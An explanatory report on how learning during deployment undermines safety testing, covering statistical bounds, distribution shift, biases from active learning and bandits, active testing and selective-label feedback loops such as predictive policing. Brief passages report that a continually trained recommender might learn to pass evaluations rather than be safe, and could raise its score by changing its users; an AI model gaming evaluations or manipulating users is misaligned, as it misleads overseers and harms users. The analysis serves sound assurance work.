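# How learning from deployment changes safety assurance: active and passive data, online and offline training

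## The two distinctions and what testing a frozen model relies on

In machine learning, a training procedure builds software by fitting a model to data, instead of a programmer writing out the rules. The model's behavior depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match the examples well enough. When such a model is used in a car, an aircraft or a hospital, somebody has to show that it is safe enough. This work is called safety assurance. The US aviation regulator FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* defines it as everything that goes into justifying that the risks are acceptable.

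Much of that work consists of testing, which is simplest when the system being tested doesn't change. Many learning systems don't, because their developers train them on a fixed dataset, freeze the weights and then release them. Others influence the data they learn from, continue to change after release, or both. These two properties weaken the evidence from testing in different ways.

### Two separate questions

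Learning systems differ in whether their own decisions affect the data they learn from, and in whether the model changes while people are using it. Data acquisition is active if the system's decisions determine which data it receives, by design or as a side effect, and passive if they neither select nor alter the data. Offline learning means training the model on a fixed dataset and then freezing it for use, while online learning means updating the model as data arrive during use. Either kind of data acquisition can occur with either kind of learning, so there are four combinations.

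| | Frozen before use (offline learning) | Updated during use (online learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions do not affect the data (passive) | Image classifier trained on a fixed dataset | Weather forecaster updated daily |
| Decisions affect the data (active) | Learner that queries for labels, later frozen | Recommender that learns from clicks |

For the image classifier, people collect photographs, label them, train the model and stop. The label-querying learner suits cases where raw data are plentiful but labels are expensive, as with medical scans that only a specialist can read. The model scores a pool of unlabelled scans, sends the specialist the ones it is least certain about, trains on the answers and repeats. When its developers freeze it, nearly every label in its dataset is there because an earlier version of the model picked that scan.

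The weather forecaster changes every day, but tomorrow's rain does not depend on today's forecast. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of predictions that change their own targets, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) list weather among the uses where feedback loops are less common. The recommender differs from the forecaster on both distinctions. It records clicks only on the items it selects, and those items can change who stays on the service and what they like. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender scored on predicting clicks can therefore improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict.

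Two learners trained on the same data can perform differently if only one of them controlled how it was collected. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested this with a design borrowed from a 1963 psychology experiment, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that steered developed adequate eyesight. The paper paired two copies of a game-playing program on 57 Atari games. Both trained on identical batches of experience in the same order, but only the active copy chose the moves that generated the experience. The passive copy generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two copies disagreed about the best move in more than 75% of game states on average.

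This is probably because an active learner that overrates a move will try it, and the bad result corrects the mistake. The passive copy makes its own mistakes, but it learns only from the active copy's moves, which aren't chosen to expose them. Starting the passive copy with the active copy's exact weights did not help. Once the active copy stopped training and only supplied data, the passive copy's play got worse in all but the easiest games. The gap narrowed when the active copy played more randomly, which added more of the rarely chosen moves to the data. The result concerns learning to act and provides little evidence about image classifiers, but it shows that data sufficient for the learner that gathered it can be inadequate for another learner.

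Batch retraining falls between offline and online learning. Developers train a new version at intervals on data gathered while earlier versions were in use. Large language models have mostly worked this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a cycle in which the company collects feedback, trains a new version, evaluates it and releases it, and the weights stay fixed between releases. Developers retrain because frozen models become outdated. Google's *Production ML systems*, a teaching guide, gives the example of a model trained once on flower purchases in July and August, which works for months and then fails badly around Valentine's Day.

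Batch retraining and online learning differ by degree. Google's guide counts anything retrained "continuously or at least frequently" as online training, and the daily weather forecaster could fit either category. The main question for safety is whether anyone tests each version before it reaches users. Yearly releases leave months for testing, but hourly releases may leave time only for an automatic check, in which case the system differs little from one that updates continuously.

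### Three meanings of "online"

The word "online" causes trouble here because three research communities use it for different things.

In learning theory, an online algorithm takes examples in sequence and updates after each one. Theorists judge it by its regret, the gap between its total loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The algorithm doesn't have to be deployed to count as online. Neural networks usually train on small batches in sequence, which is close to online learning in this sense, even when the data are already stored on disk and the model never changes after training.

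In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, "online" means interacting with an environment. The program learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish three arrangements in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In the online arrangement, each policy learns from data it has just collected (on-policy data). In the classic off-policy arrangement, the current policy learns from the stored experience of all the policies so far and adds its own. In the offline arrangement, the new policy learns from data that some other policy collected once, and it interacts with the environment only after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the offline arrangement when exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible, and warns that safety then depends on what the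 dataset covers.

In "online reinforcement learning", "online" describes the source of the data, so it belongs with the distinction between active and passive data. A robot controller can learn this way through millions of trials in a simulator and then run in a factory for ten years with the same weights.

The remaining meaning of "online" is that the system changes during service. This meaning matters most for assurance, and this report uses it from here on. The FAA makes the same distinction but avoids the terms "online" and "offline", partly because "on-line" suggests a system connected to the internet. It instead distinguishes "learned AI", which stays under the designer's control, from "learning AI", which adapts in the operational environment.

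Continual learning is better defined as any lasting change to a deployed system from its experience, whether in its weights or in a stored memory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term only for changes to the weights. It excludes systems that look up documents or remember past chats, because an operator can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to treat the two differently when repairing a fault, but a weaker one when testing. A tester who examined an assistant with an empty memory has not tested it with six months of stored notes, even if its weights are unchanged.

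### The safety argument for a frozen model

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The international standard quoted in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) calls it a "reasoned, auditable artefact" and requires it to state its assumptions explicitly. The paper's worked example is a component that detects stop signs for a car. The top-level claim is that the component misses a sign without giving a warning in fewer than 0.2% of encounters. The evidence is a test on 100,000 German street images, each containing a stop sign. For 99.99% confidence in the claim, the component must miss the sign in fewer than 149 images.

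The failure rate is the percentage of images encountered by the car on which the component fails. Software given the same input in the same state always produces the same output, so the element of chance comes from which images the car encounters. The rate therefore depends on both the model and the stream of cases, and it can change when either does.

Applying the number from the test to the road requires assuming that the test cases resemble the cases in use, that they are independent of the model, and that the tested model is the one in use. Statisticians usually cover much of this with the phrase "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), which means that every case is a separate draw from one unchanging source, so no draw affects another and the mix of cases stays the same.

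When all of this holds, a tester who runs 3,000 independent cases and sees no failures can put a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the true failure rate, or one failure in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the p at which that chance is 5%, because any higher rate would make a run with no failures even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

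This is known in medicine as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it rather than take a series of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe. Tighter bounds require many more cases, and a bound of one in a million takes three million cases without a failure. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 30 of the 3,000 driving cases were in fog, the bound for fog alone is 3/30, or 10%.

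Some engineers prefer a Bayesian estimate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) initially assumes that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updates on the test results, which gives an estimate of (failures + 1)/(n + 2). For 3,000 cases with no failures, that is about 0.03%. The rule of three gives a higher figure, 0.1%, because it calculates an upper limit rather than an average. Both calculations assume that failures occur independently and with a constant probability per demand.

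#### Test cases that resemble use

Two testers can honestly report different accuracies for the same model if their test sets contain different mixes of cases, as Wiesbrock (2026) shows in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7%, which either tester could have found by reweighting the results. Reweighting requires knowing the true mix, which is hard to know for a road or an airspace. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counts confidence about performance on unseen operational data among the main challenges of assuring learned components.

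The component may also be used outside the tested range, for example when the German car drives into France or the authorities redesign the sign. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, that every such use fails, so the overall failure rate is at most q(1 − s) + s, where q is the failure rate inside the tested range and s is the share of uses outside it. If s is 0.05%, the component has to show a failure rate of at most 0.15% in testing to meet its 0.2% target. If s reaches 0.2%, no test result can show that the component meets the target. Kläs and colleagues also let s grow over time, so the test evidence gets weaker even if the model is frozen.

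#### Test cases that are independent

If test cases depend on one another, the number of cases can overstate the evidence. Suppose 3,000 images come from 60 drives, and images from the same drive tend to pass or fail together. The tester then has something closer to 60 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is nearer 5% than 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that an assessor who cannot rule out such correlation may need an infeasible number of failure-free runs, and should have strong evidence of reliability from other sources before testing starts.

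The other kind is dependence between the cases and the model. The test may already have influenced the model in some way. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have tuned a system's settings to pass. The effect can be large even without bad faith. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes 3,000 cases without a failure about 5% of the time. A developer who tries 20 equally flawed versions and keeps any that passes has about a 64% chance of finding one, provided the versions fail on different cases. The 0.1% bound no longer follows from a clean run selected this way.

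#### The same model in test and in use

People seldom write down the assumption that the product tested is the product that ships, because for most products it is obviously true. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a safety institute's test report is worth something because the model in the laboratory is the model that ships. US aviation policy relies on the same assumption for learned AI, where assurance "can be performed as part of the system design and validation", according to the regulator, quoted in Urban Air Mobility News. The policy treats learning AI differently because such systems may adapt in ways that end up "weakening their original safety profile", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

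### Distribution shift, from outside and from the system itself

When the cases in use stop resembling the cases in the training or test data, the result is distribution shift. The distribution in question is the relative frequency of every combination of an input x (a photograph, a patient's record) and a correct answer y (the animal, the outcome). It can move in several ways, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts them by which part moves:

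- Covariate shift changes the inputs but leaves the right answer for each input alone. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to classify cartoons.
- Label shift changes how common each answer is, while the inputs belonging to each answer look as they did before. Wiesbrock's two testers differed from Germany in this way.
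- Concept shift changes the answer that goes with a given input. The same customer with the same browsing history is likelier to buy flowers in February.
- Sub-population shift keeps the same groups of cases but mixes them in new proportions.

This sorting does not cover the cause of the shift, which matters a good deal for a system that learns from deployment. Some shift comes from outside the system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash predictor that is trained on summer data and is then used on snowy roads. Other shift is self-induced, meaning that the system's own decisions cause it. A news recommender that favours inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, which is covariate shift, or change what the remaining readers want, which is concept shift. Self-induced shift need not be harmful. A collision alarm that works well changes its own data by making collisions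 rarer, as its designers hoped.

Hospitals experience both outside shift and shift caused by the systems they deploy. In Fybish and Susnjak's examples, an ageing population is an outside shift. A triage system that changes when patients arrive causes covariate shift. A model that flags patients likely to return after discharge causes concept shift if the flag leads to extra care that works, because patients with the same records now stay well.

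In real deployments, data usually shift both because the outside world changes and because people respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models the data at each moment as a mixture, with a weight between 0 and 1 on outside change and the remainder on the population's response to the deployed model. A tester cannot determine this weight from a drop in accuracy alone. Outside change often has precedents that a tester can add to the test set, such as snow from last winter's data. But the shift caused by a new system begins only when the system is released, so no dataset collected beforehand contains it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls the resulting difference between performance on historical data and performance in use the "train-test-deploy gap", and adds that stronger policies may cause larger shifts. If so, a policy can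 score better on historical data while that score becomes a less reliable predictor of its performance in use.

### Which kind of feedback breaks which assumption

The weather forecaster changes in use but does not affect its data. The version in use on Friday is therefore not the one tested on Monday. The rest of the argument still holds fairly well, because each new day supplies a case that the forecaster has not yet learned from and could not have influenced. However, neighbouring days are alike, so a month of them provides less evidence than 30 independent tests.

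Once frozen, the label-querying learner is the same model in the test and in use, but testing it on the scans it queried gives a biased estimate of its accuracy. Those scans were selected because they were hard for the model, so they are not independent of it and do not resemble the scans a hospital sees. Labelling a separate random sample for the test avoids both problems.

Freezing a model does not prevent self-induced shift. The hospital model that flags patients likely to return may have learned passively from old records and never changed since, but its flags still alter which patients come back. Although the model in use is the one that was tested, the conditions of use no longer resemble those of the test. The problem gets worse if developers later retrain the model on outcomes that its flags have altered.

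The click-trained recommender can break all of the assumptions at once. Its logs cover only what it showed, its users change in response to it, and its weights change over the course of a day, so it may lose properties it had when tested. Testing it more often is the natural response, but the test queries may enter the data it learns from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that the system may then learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe, and the test cases would no longer be independent of the model.

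Batch retraining fixes one of these faults. If developers freeze each new version and test it before release, the tested model is again the one in use, at least until the next release. But the decisions of earlier versions still influence the data each new version learns from, and they also influence the test if developers draw its cases from the same logs.

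## How choosing which data to collect biases measurements

When a learner's decisions determine which data it receives, its records are a skewed sample of the cases it will meet in use. Even if every record is accurate, an average over them can be too high or too low, depending on how the learner selects. Testers can often correct this error if they know each case's chance of selection.

### Querying the hardest cases

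The learner that queries a specialist for labels is an example of pool-based active learning. Suppose its pool holds 1,000 medical scans. It starts with labels for a few scans picked at random. In each round, it scores the unlabelled scans, asks the specialist to label those with the highest scores, and retrains, until the labelling budget runs out. The score estimates how much a scan's label would improve the model. The simplest method, uncertainty sampling, gives the highest scores to scans near the model's boundary between "healthy" and "diseased".

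Active learning usually reduces the number of labels needed, but it can leave parts of the data unsampled. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) gives an example in which the starting labels all come from two groups of cases. The learner keeps querying near the boundary between those groups, so it may never detect its errors on a third group elsewhere.

The error rate on the queried scans is also misleading. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 scans are easy and the model gets 2% of them wrong, while the other 100 are hard and it gets 30% wrong. That makes 18 + 30 = 48 mistakes, an error rate of 4.8%. If the learner queries 50 easy scans and 50 hard ones, the expected number of mistakes is 1 + 15 = 16, an error rate of 16%. This is more than three times the model's error rate in use.

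Overstating the error can matter for safety because the size of the overstatement varies between models. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that it is larger for overconfident models, which makes it harder to tell which of two models is better. A learner that avoids the cases where it is confidently wrong would understate its error instead.

### Weighting by one over the selection probability

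Inverse-probability weighting corrects this bias by counting a queried scan more heavily the less likely it was to be queried. Let L be the loss on a scan (1 if the model gets it wrong, 0 if not) and p the probability that the learner queries it. For each queried scan, the tester adds L/p to a running total. A scan therefore contributes L/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is p × L/p = L. Dividing the total by the number of scans in the pool gives the true error rate on average.

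In the example, the learner queries half of the hard scans, so each queried hard scan counts twice. It queries one in 18 of the easy scans, so each of those counts 18 times. The expected total is 1 × 18 + 15 × 2 = 48 mistakes, which is correct. The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can still be inaccurate, because one extra mistake on an easy scan would raise it by 1.8 percentage points.

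The method fails when some cases have no chance of being selected, such as loan applicants whom a lender always rejects. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* that the estimate is then too low by exactly the loss those cases would have contributed. If the learner never queried the hard scans, the estimate would be 1.8% instead of 4.8%. A learner that always picks the top-scoring case has this problem because every other case has zero probability of selection. Querying a random case some of the time fixes this, as does turning the scores into probabilities and sampling from them.

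The selection probabilities also change after each query, because the model retrains and the pool shrinks. Suppose the pool has N cases and the learner draws the m-th case with probability q from those still unlabelled. The tester already knows the losses on the earlier m − 1 cases. The new loss divided by q estimates the total loss on all the cases that were unlabelled before the draw. Adding the known losses to this estimate and dividing by N gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's average loss.

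Farquhar and colleagues call the average of these M estimates the plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE. It has an odd flaw: it gives more weight to cases drawn early, even when the learner draws at random. Their levelled version, LURE, fixes this by averaging the queried losses with the weights

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

The product (N − m + 1)q is the case's probability of being selected divided by its probability under uniform random selection. If the two probabilities are equal, the weight is 1. For the first of 100 queries from a pool of 1,000, a case ten times as likely to be selected as under uniform selection gets a weight of about 0.19, and a case one-tenth as likely gets about 9.1.

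Weighting can also make an estimate more precise than random sampling would. If the learner drew each case with a probability q proportional to its loss, the newest loss divided by q would equal the total remaining loss whichever case it drew, so the estimate would be exact. This requires knowing the losses in advance, but using good guesses of them provides some of the benefit.

### Why the correction may not help training

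Correcting the bias in training is less clearly useful. When Farquhar and colleagues weighted the training losses to correct the bias, linear regression improved, but neural networks that classified handwritten digits got slightly worse. Linear regression fits one straight line to all the points together, so too many unusual points pull the line away from the rest.

The proposed explanation is that the uncorrected bias had been offsetting overfitting. A flexible model fits its training cases better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new cases. Querying hard cases raises the training loss, which partly cancels that error. The weights correct for the choice of hard cases but not for overfitting, so the training loss is again too low.

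Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. Depth uncertainty networks favour simpler functions when data are scarce, and they overfitted less than the comparison networks. The weights should therefore have helped them, as they helped linear regression, but performance barely changed. Murray and colleagues suspect that the weights add enough random variation to cancel the gain from removing the bias.

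The dispute does not affect testing, because testing does not fit the model to the test cases, so there is no overfitting for the bias to offset.

Even after weighting, the data will not suit every later model. Van Tulder and Loog argue that any active learner must undersample some kinds of case, and that a different model may need those cases. Weights restore the undersampled cases' share of the total but cannot supply the missing detail. A team that trains a new type of model on scans selected by an old model may do worse than if it had labelled randomly chosen scans.

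### Favouring options that have done well

Bandit algorithms repeatedly choose between options with unknown average payoffs, trying an option more often if it has done well. A clinical trial can use one to send more patients to the treatments that look promising. The trial's records then contain many successes, so one might expect them to overstate how well the treatments work.

In fact the opposite happens. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that each option's sample mean is, on average, at or below its true mean. The theorem has two conditions:

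- If the algorithm would choose an option after poor results, it would also choose it after better ones, other things being equal.
- When the algorithm passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it chooses.

Many common bandit algorithms meet both conditions. The bias is zero only if an option's results do not affect how often the algorithm tries it.

This happens because later data corrects lucky starts more than unlucky ones. If an option starts with a lucky run, the algorithm tries it again, and the new results pull its measured mean back towards the truth. If it starts with an unlucky run, the algorithm tries it less, so its measured mean stays too low.

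The smallest example takes three rounds. Two options each succeed half the time. The algorithm tries each one once, then gives the third try to whichever did better, with ties going to option 1. The first two tries have four equally likely outcomes:

| Option 1's first try | Option 2's first try | Third try goes to | Option 1's expected sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | Option 1 | 0.75 |
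| Success | Failure | Option 1 | 0.75 |
| Failure | Failure | Option 1 | 0.25 |
| Failure | Success | Option 2 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.4375, so the bias is −0.0625. The bias comes entirely from the bottom row, where a second try would have raised the expected mean to 0.25 and the overall average to 0.5. Nie and colleagues give the first option's bias as −½ × a(1 − a) × b, where a and b are the success rates of the first and second options.

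If many teams ran this experiment and pooled their individual tries, they would measure a success rate of 0.5 for option 1. Averaging the runs' means instead gives a biased estimate, because a run that stopped after one failure counts as much as a run with two tries. A team with only one run cannot remove the bias by pooling.

The theorem applies to any payoff, including failures found in safety testing. Suppose a tester tries to make an AI system fail, and makes more attempts with the types of attack that have already worked. The tester is in effect running a bandit algorithm with failures as the payoff. If the two conditions hold, the measured failure rate for each type of attack will be too low on average, and the system will look safer than it is.

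Stopping rules can instead bias the mean upward. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) considers an experimenter who stops once an option's mean crosses an upper limit. Lucky runs end early while unlucky ones continue, so the mean is too high on average.

### How fast the bias shrinks, and when it matters

More data reduces the bias, but sometimes very slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) calculate the rate in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* for a family of algorithms that includes UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm. In each round, UCB1 picks the option with the highest score, which is the option's sample mean plus a bonus of √(2 log t / n). Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times UCB1 has tried that option. The bonus makes it return to options it has rarely tried.

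The useful measure is the standardised bias, which is the bias divided by the standard error (the typical size of the random error in a mean). Under UCB1, an option's standardised bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds, unless that option is the single best one. Increasing T from 1,000 to a million doubles log T, which reduces the standardised bias by only about 29%.

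A larger bonus reduces the bias faster because the number of tries depends less on luck. It also sends more tries to worse options. In Wang and colleagues' formulas, doubling the bonus halves the standardised bias but roughly quadruples the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

How much this distorts a confidence interval depends on the option:

- If one option is clearly the best, UCB1 ends up trying it almost every time regardless of early luck, and the bias is negligible.
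- If an option is clearly worse, UCB1 tries it only about log T times. Its interval is wide anyway, and the small sample is a bigger problem than the bias.
- If several options tie for best, each gets many tries and a narrow interval, but the bias remains close to the standard error in size. Here the distortion is worst.

Wang and colleagues give an example with three tied options. A one-sided test at the 5% level should wrongly indicate that an option's mean is below its true value 5% of the time, but the error rate is 6.8% after 1,000 rounds and still about 6.6% after 10,000. An ordinary two-sided interval has an overall error rate closer to the intended level, because it misses more often on one side and less often on the other, and the two nearly cancel.

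Safety claims are often one-sided, for example that a failure rate is below some limit. If a tester concentrates on successful attacks, the extra errors would be on the dangerous side, and too many unsafe systems would pass.

Inverse-probability weighting cannot correct the bias in data collected by UCB1, because UCB1 always picks the top-scoring option and so gives every other option a selection probability of zero. Algorithms that choose at random can avoid this problem if their selection probabilities stay well above zero. In simulations from *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026), 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time for algorithms with a fixed minimum probability. An algorithm whose minimum probability shrank over time did slightly worse in some settings.

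Choosing options at random does not by itself make the usual confidence intervals reliable. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) reports that the number of times each option is tried can be unstable, which undermines those intervals. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025), Cho, Bibaut and Kallus simulate the experiment to estimate how much the sample mean varies under the algorithm that collected the data. Their intervals reached the intended coverage and were up to 50% narrower.

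### Choosing test cases on purpose

Selecting cases unevenly can also improve a test. In the earlier driving example, only 30 of 3,000 failure-free test cases were in fog, so the upper bound on the failure rate in fog was 10%. If a tester instead draws 1,500 of the 3,000 cases from fog and again sees no failures, that bound falls to 0.2%. But the bound for all driving rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%, because only 1,500 cases now cover clear weather, which makes up 99% of driving.

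Active testing automates this choice. In the method of Kossen and colleagues, a surrogate model predicts where the tested model is likely to be wrong. The tester draws cases in proportion to their predicted loss, has them labelled and applies the LURE weights. On image classifiers, the method matched the precision of random testing with a quarter to half as many labels. The tester has to save each case's selection probability when drawing it, because the surrogate may change after the next label arrives.

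The surrogate should differ from the model being tested. When Kossen and colleagues used a standard image classifier as its own surrogate, the estimates were worse than with random sampling. A model that is confidently wrong about a case predicts a low loss for it, so the tester rarely selects it. Kossen and colleagues also gave every case a minimum probability of being selected, which stops a bad prediction from producing a very large weight.

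Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to language models in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. On text classification, it typically cut estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random testing. A surrogate with 7 billion weights could guide the testing of a model with 70 billion. In one case the method did badly because of wrong labels. The tested model had an especially high loss on 45 examples, and 75% of those were mislabelled. Active testing is more likely to select cases where the model and the label seem likely to disagree, so it is especially vulnerable to labelling mistakes.

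For models that write out their answers, adapted versions of LURE did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks, according to *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The surrogate gave low selection probabilities to questions that were difficult for the tested model, and the resulting large weights dominated the estimate. The paper's alternative sorts the questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers vary in meaning, then samples at random within each group. All questions in a group have the same weight, so a poor prediction about one question distorts the estimate less. This method reduced the number of labels needed by 22.9% on average, a smaller reduction than for image classifiers.

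Another way to avoid large weights is to use the surrogate to fill in the missing labels, as *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) does. However, the surrogate's mistakes then directly affect the result. Berrada and colleagues found that, with surrogates that needed little compute, this method was usually less accurate than weighting.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*. A model that takes little compute predicts every label, which gives a predicted loss for every case and an exact average of those losses over the pool. The tester then estimates that average from the queried cases alone. The gap between this estimate and the exact average shows how unrepresentative the queried cases are, and the tester subtracts a fixed multiple of it from the main estimate of the true loss. The result stays unbiased even if the predictions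 are poor. With the best multiple, a correlation of 0.8 between the two estimates would cut the variance to 36% of its original value.

Choosing which cases to test can reduce the number of tests most when failures are rare, since random testing needs three million cases without a failure to support a bound of one in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) monitors a language model's partly written answers and samples more from those that seem likely to end in a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which kinds of question cause failures, asks more of those and reweights the results. To limit the weights, it mixes in questions drawn at their normal frequency. If these make up a tenth of the test, no weight can exceed ten, and even a type of question that the search overlooked keeps at least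 a tenth of its normal chance of selection.

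## Systems that see outcomes only where they act

A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Its records eventually show defaults by people it should have refused, but never show which refused applicants it should have accepted. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for this problem and uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them.

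Selective labels are harder to correct than the skewed samples of active learning. A team with unlabelled scans can pay a specialist to read any of them, but a lender cannot find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Inverse-probability weights cannot help either if the lender refuses everyone below a cut-off score.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and the lender accepts 600, of whom 30 default, so 5% of the acceptances were mistakes. Anywhere from none to all of the 400 refusals could also have been mistakes, so the share of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. A million more applicants wouldn't narrow that range if the lender treated them the same way.

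The decision that reveals the outcome determines which mistakes stay hidden. A lender learns which of its loans went bad but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so the hidden mistakes mostly hurt the people it turned away. In medicine, the hidden mistakes can be the dangerous ones, because they include missed disease. If only patients sent for a definitive test get a diagnosis, the records omit disease in everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical statisticians have long studied this as "verification bias".

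### Measuring accuracy on accepted cases

Testing a credit model on accepted applicants makes it look better than it is, because an earlier model chose them as the least risky. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues could check this in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) because they had a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, describes such a sample, in which the German lender Kreditech granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. These applicants defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of those accepted in the usual way.

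The missing outcomes can also change which model looks best. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) compared three models on 390,644 applications to the US lender LendingClub, of which 53,367 had become loans with known outcomes. It ranked the models by tail risk, measured as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. A logistic regression that counted each default twice performed best on borrowers but worst in the estimates for all applicants. Those estimates rely heavily on extrapolation, because 180,903 applicants had credit scores below the lender's minimum and none of them got a loan.

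### An urn model of predictive policing

The problem can get worse when a system retrains on the outcomes it sees. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, and police use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. The crimes that officers discover on patrol then enter the data for the next forecast.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and the balls of each colour represent the crimes recorded in one district. Each day has three steps:

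1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the district of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

The model assumes that the officer finds crime at the district's true rate, so any error comes from the feedback loop rather than from prejudice. The goal is to patrol each district in proportion to its share of the crime.

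If the two districts have equal crime rates, each should get half the patrols. Instead, A's share settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 90 balls for A and 10 for B, A's share usually settles within a few percentage points of 90%, so a lopsided starting record becomes permanent. An officer who chose the district by tossing a fair coin each day would collect data showing that the rates are equal.

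Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, when it should get about 52%. From an even start, B gains 11 balls on average for every 10 that A gains. The officer then visits B more often, which increases B's gains further.

However, this can take a very long time. A's count grows roughly as the 10/11 power of B's, so from an even start, B's count would have to multiply by about 31 billion before B got 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, two districts this similar would behave much as if their crime rates were equal, and the starting counts would matter more than the difference in rates. Larger differences in crime rates take effect sooner.

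Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. These reports add balls for both districts every day, so neither district can disappear from the data. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, B's long-run share of patrols in the model is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. The error grows with the difference in crime rates. For two Oakland districts with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, the one with more crime gets about 60% of the patrols instead of 56.7%. These results assume that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts, but Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

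The correction filters discovered crimes before they enter the data. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the filter discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, the two districts then add balls at the same rate, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. This has the same effect as inverse-probability weighting but discards records instead of weighting them. Residents' reports skip the filter because they do not depend on patrols. The filter discards 82% of all discoveries in this example, and it works only if the officer visits both districts at least occasionally.

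### Experiments with PredPol

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on police records of drug crime in Oakland. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac also estimated drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, and found it much more evenly spread than arrests. When they ran the algorithm for each day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups had similar estimated drug use.

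Up to this point the crime records were real, but no officer acted on the forecasts. Lum and Isaac then simulated the feedback by adding 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm would have sent police and including them in the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose relative to everywhere else. The 20% is an assumption, so the experiment shows how the algorithm responds when police discover more crimes, but not how many more real patrols would discover.

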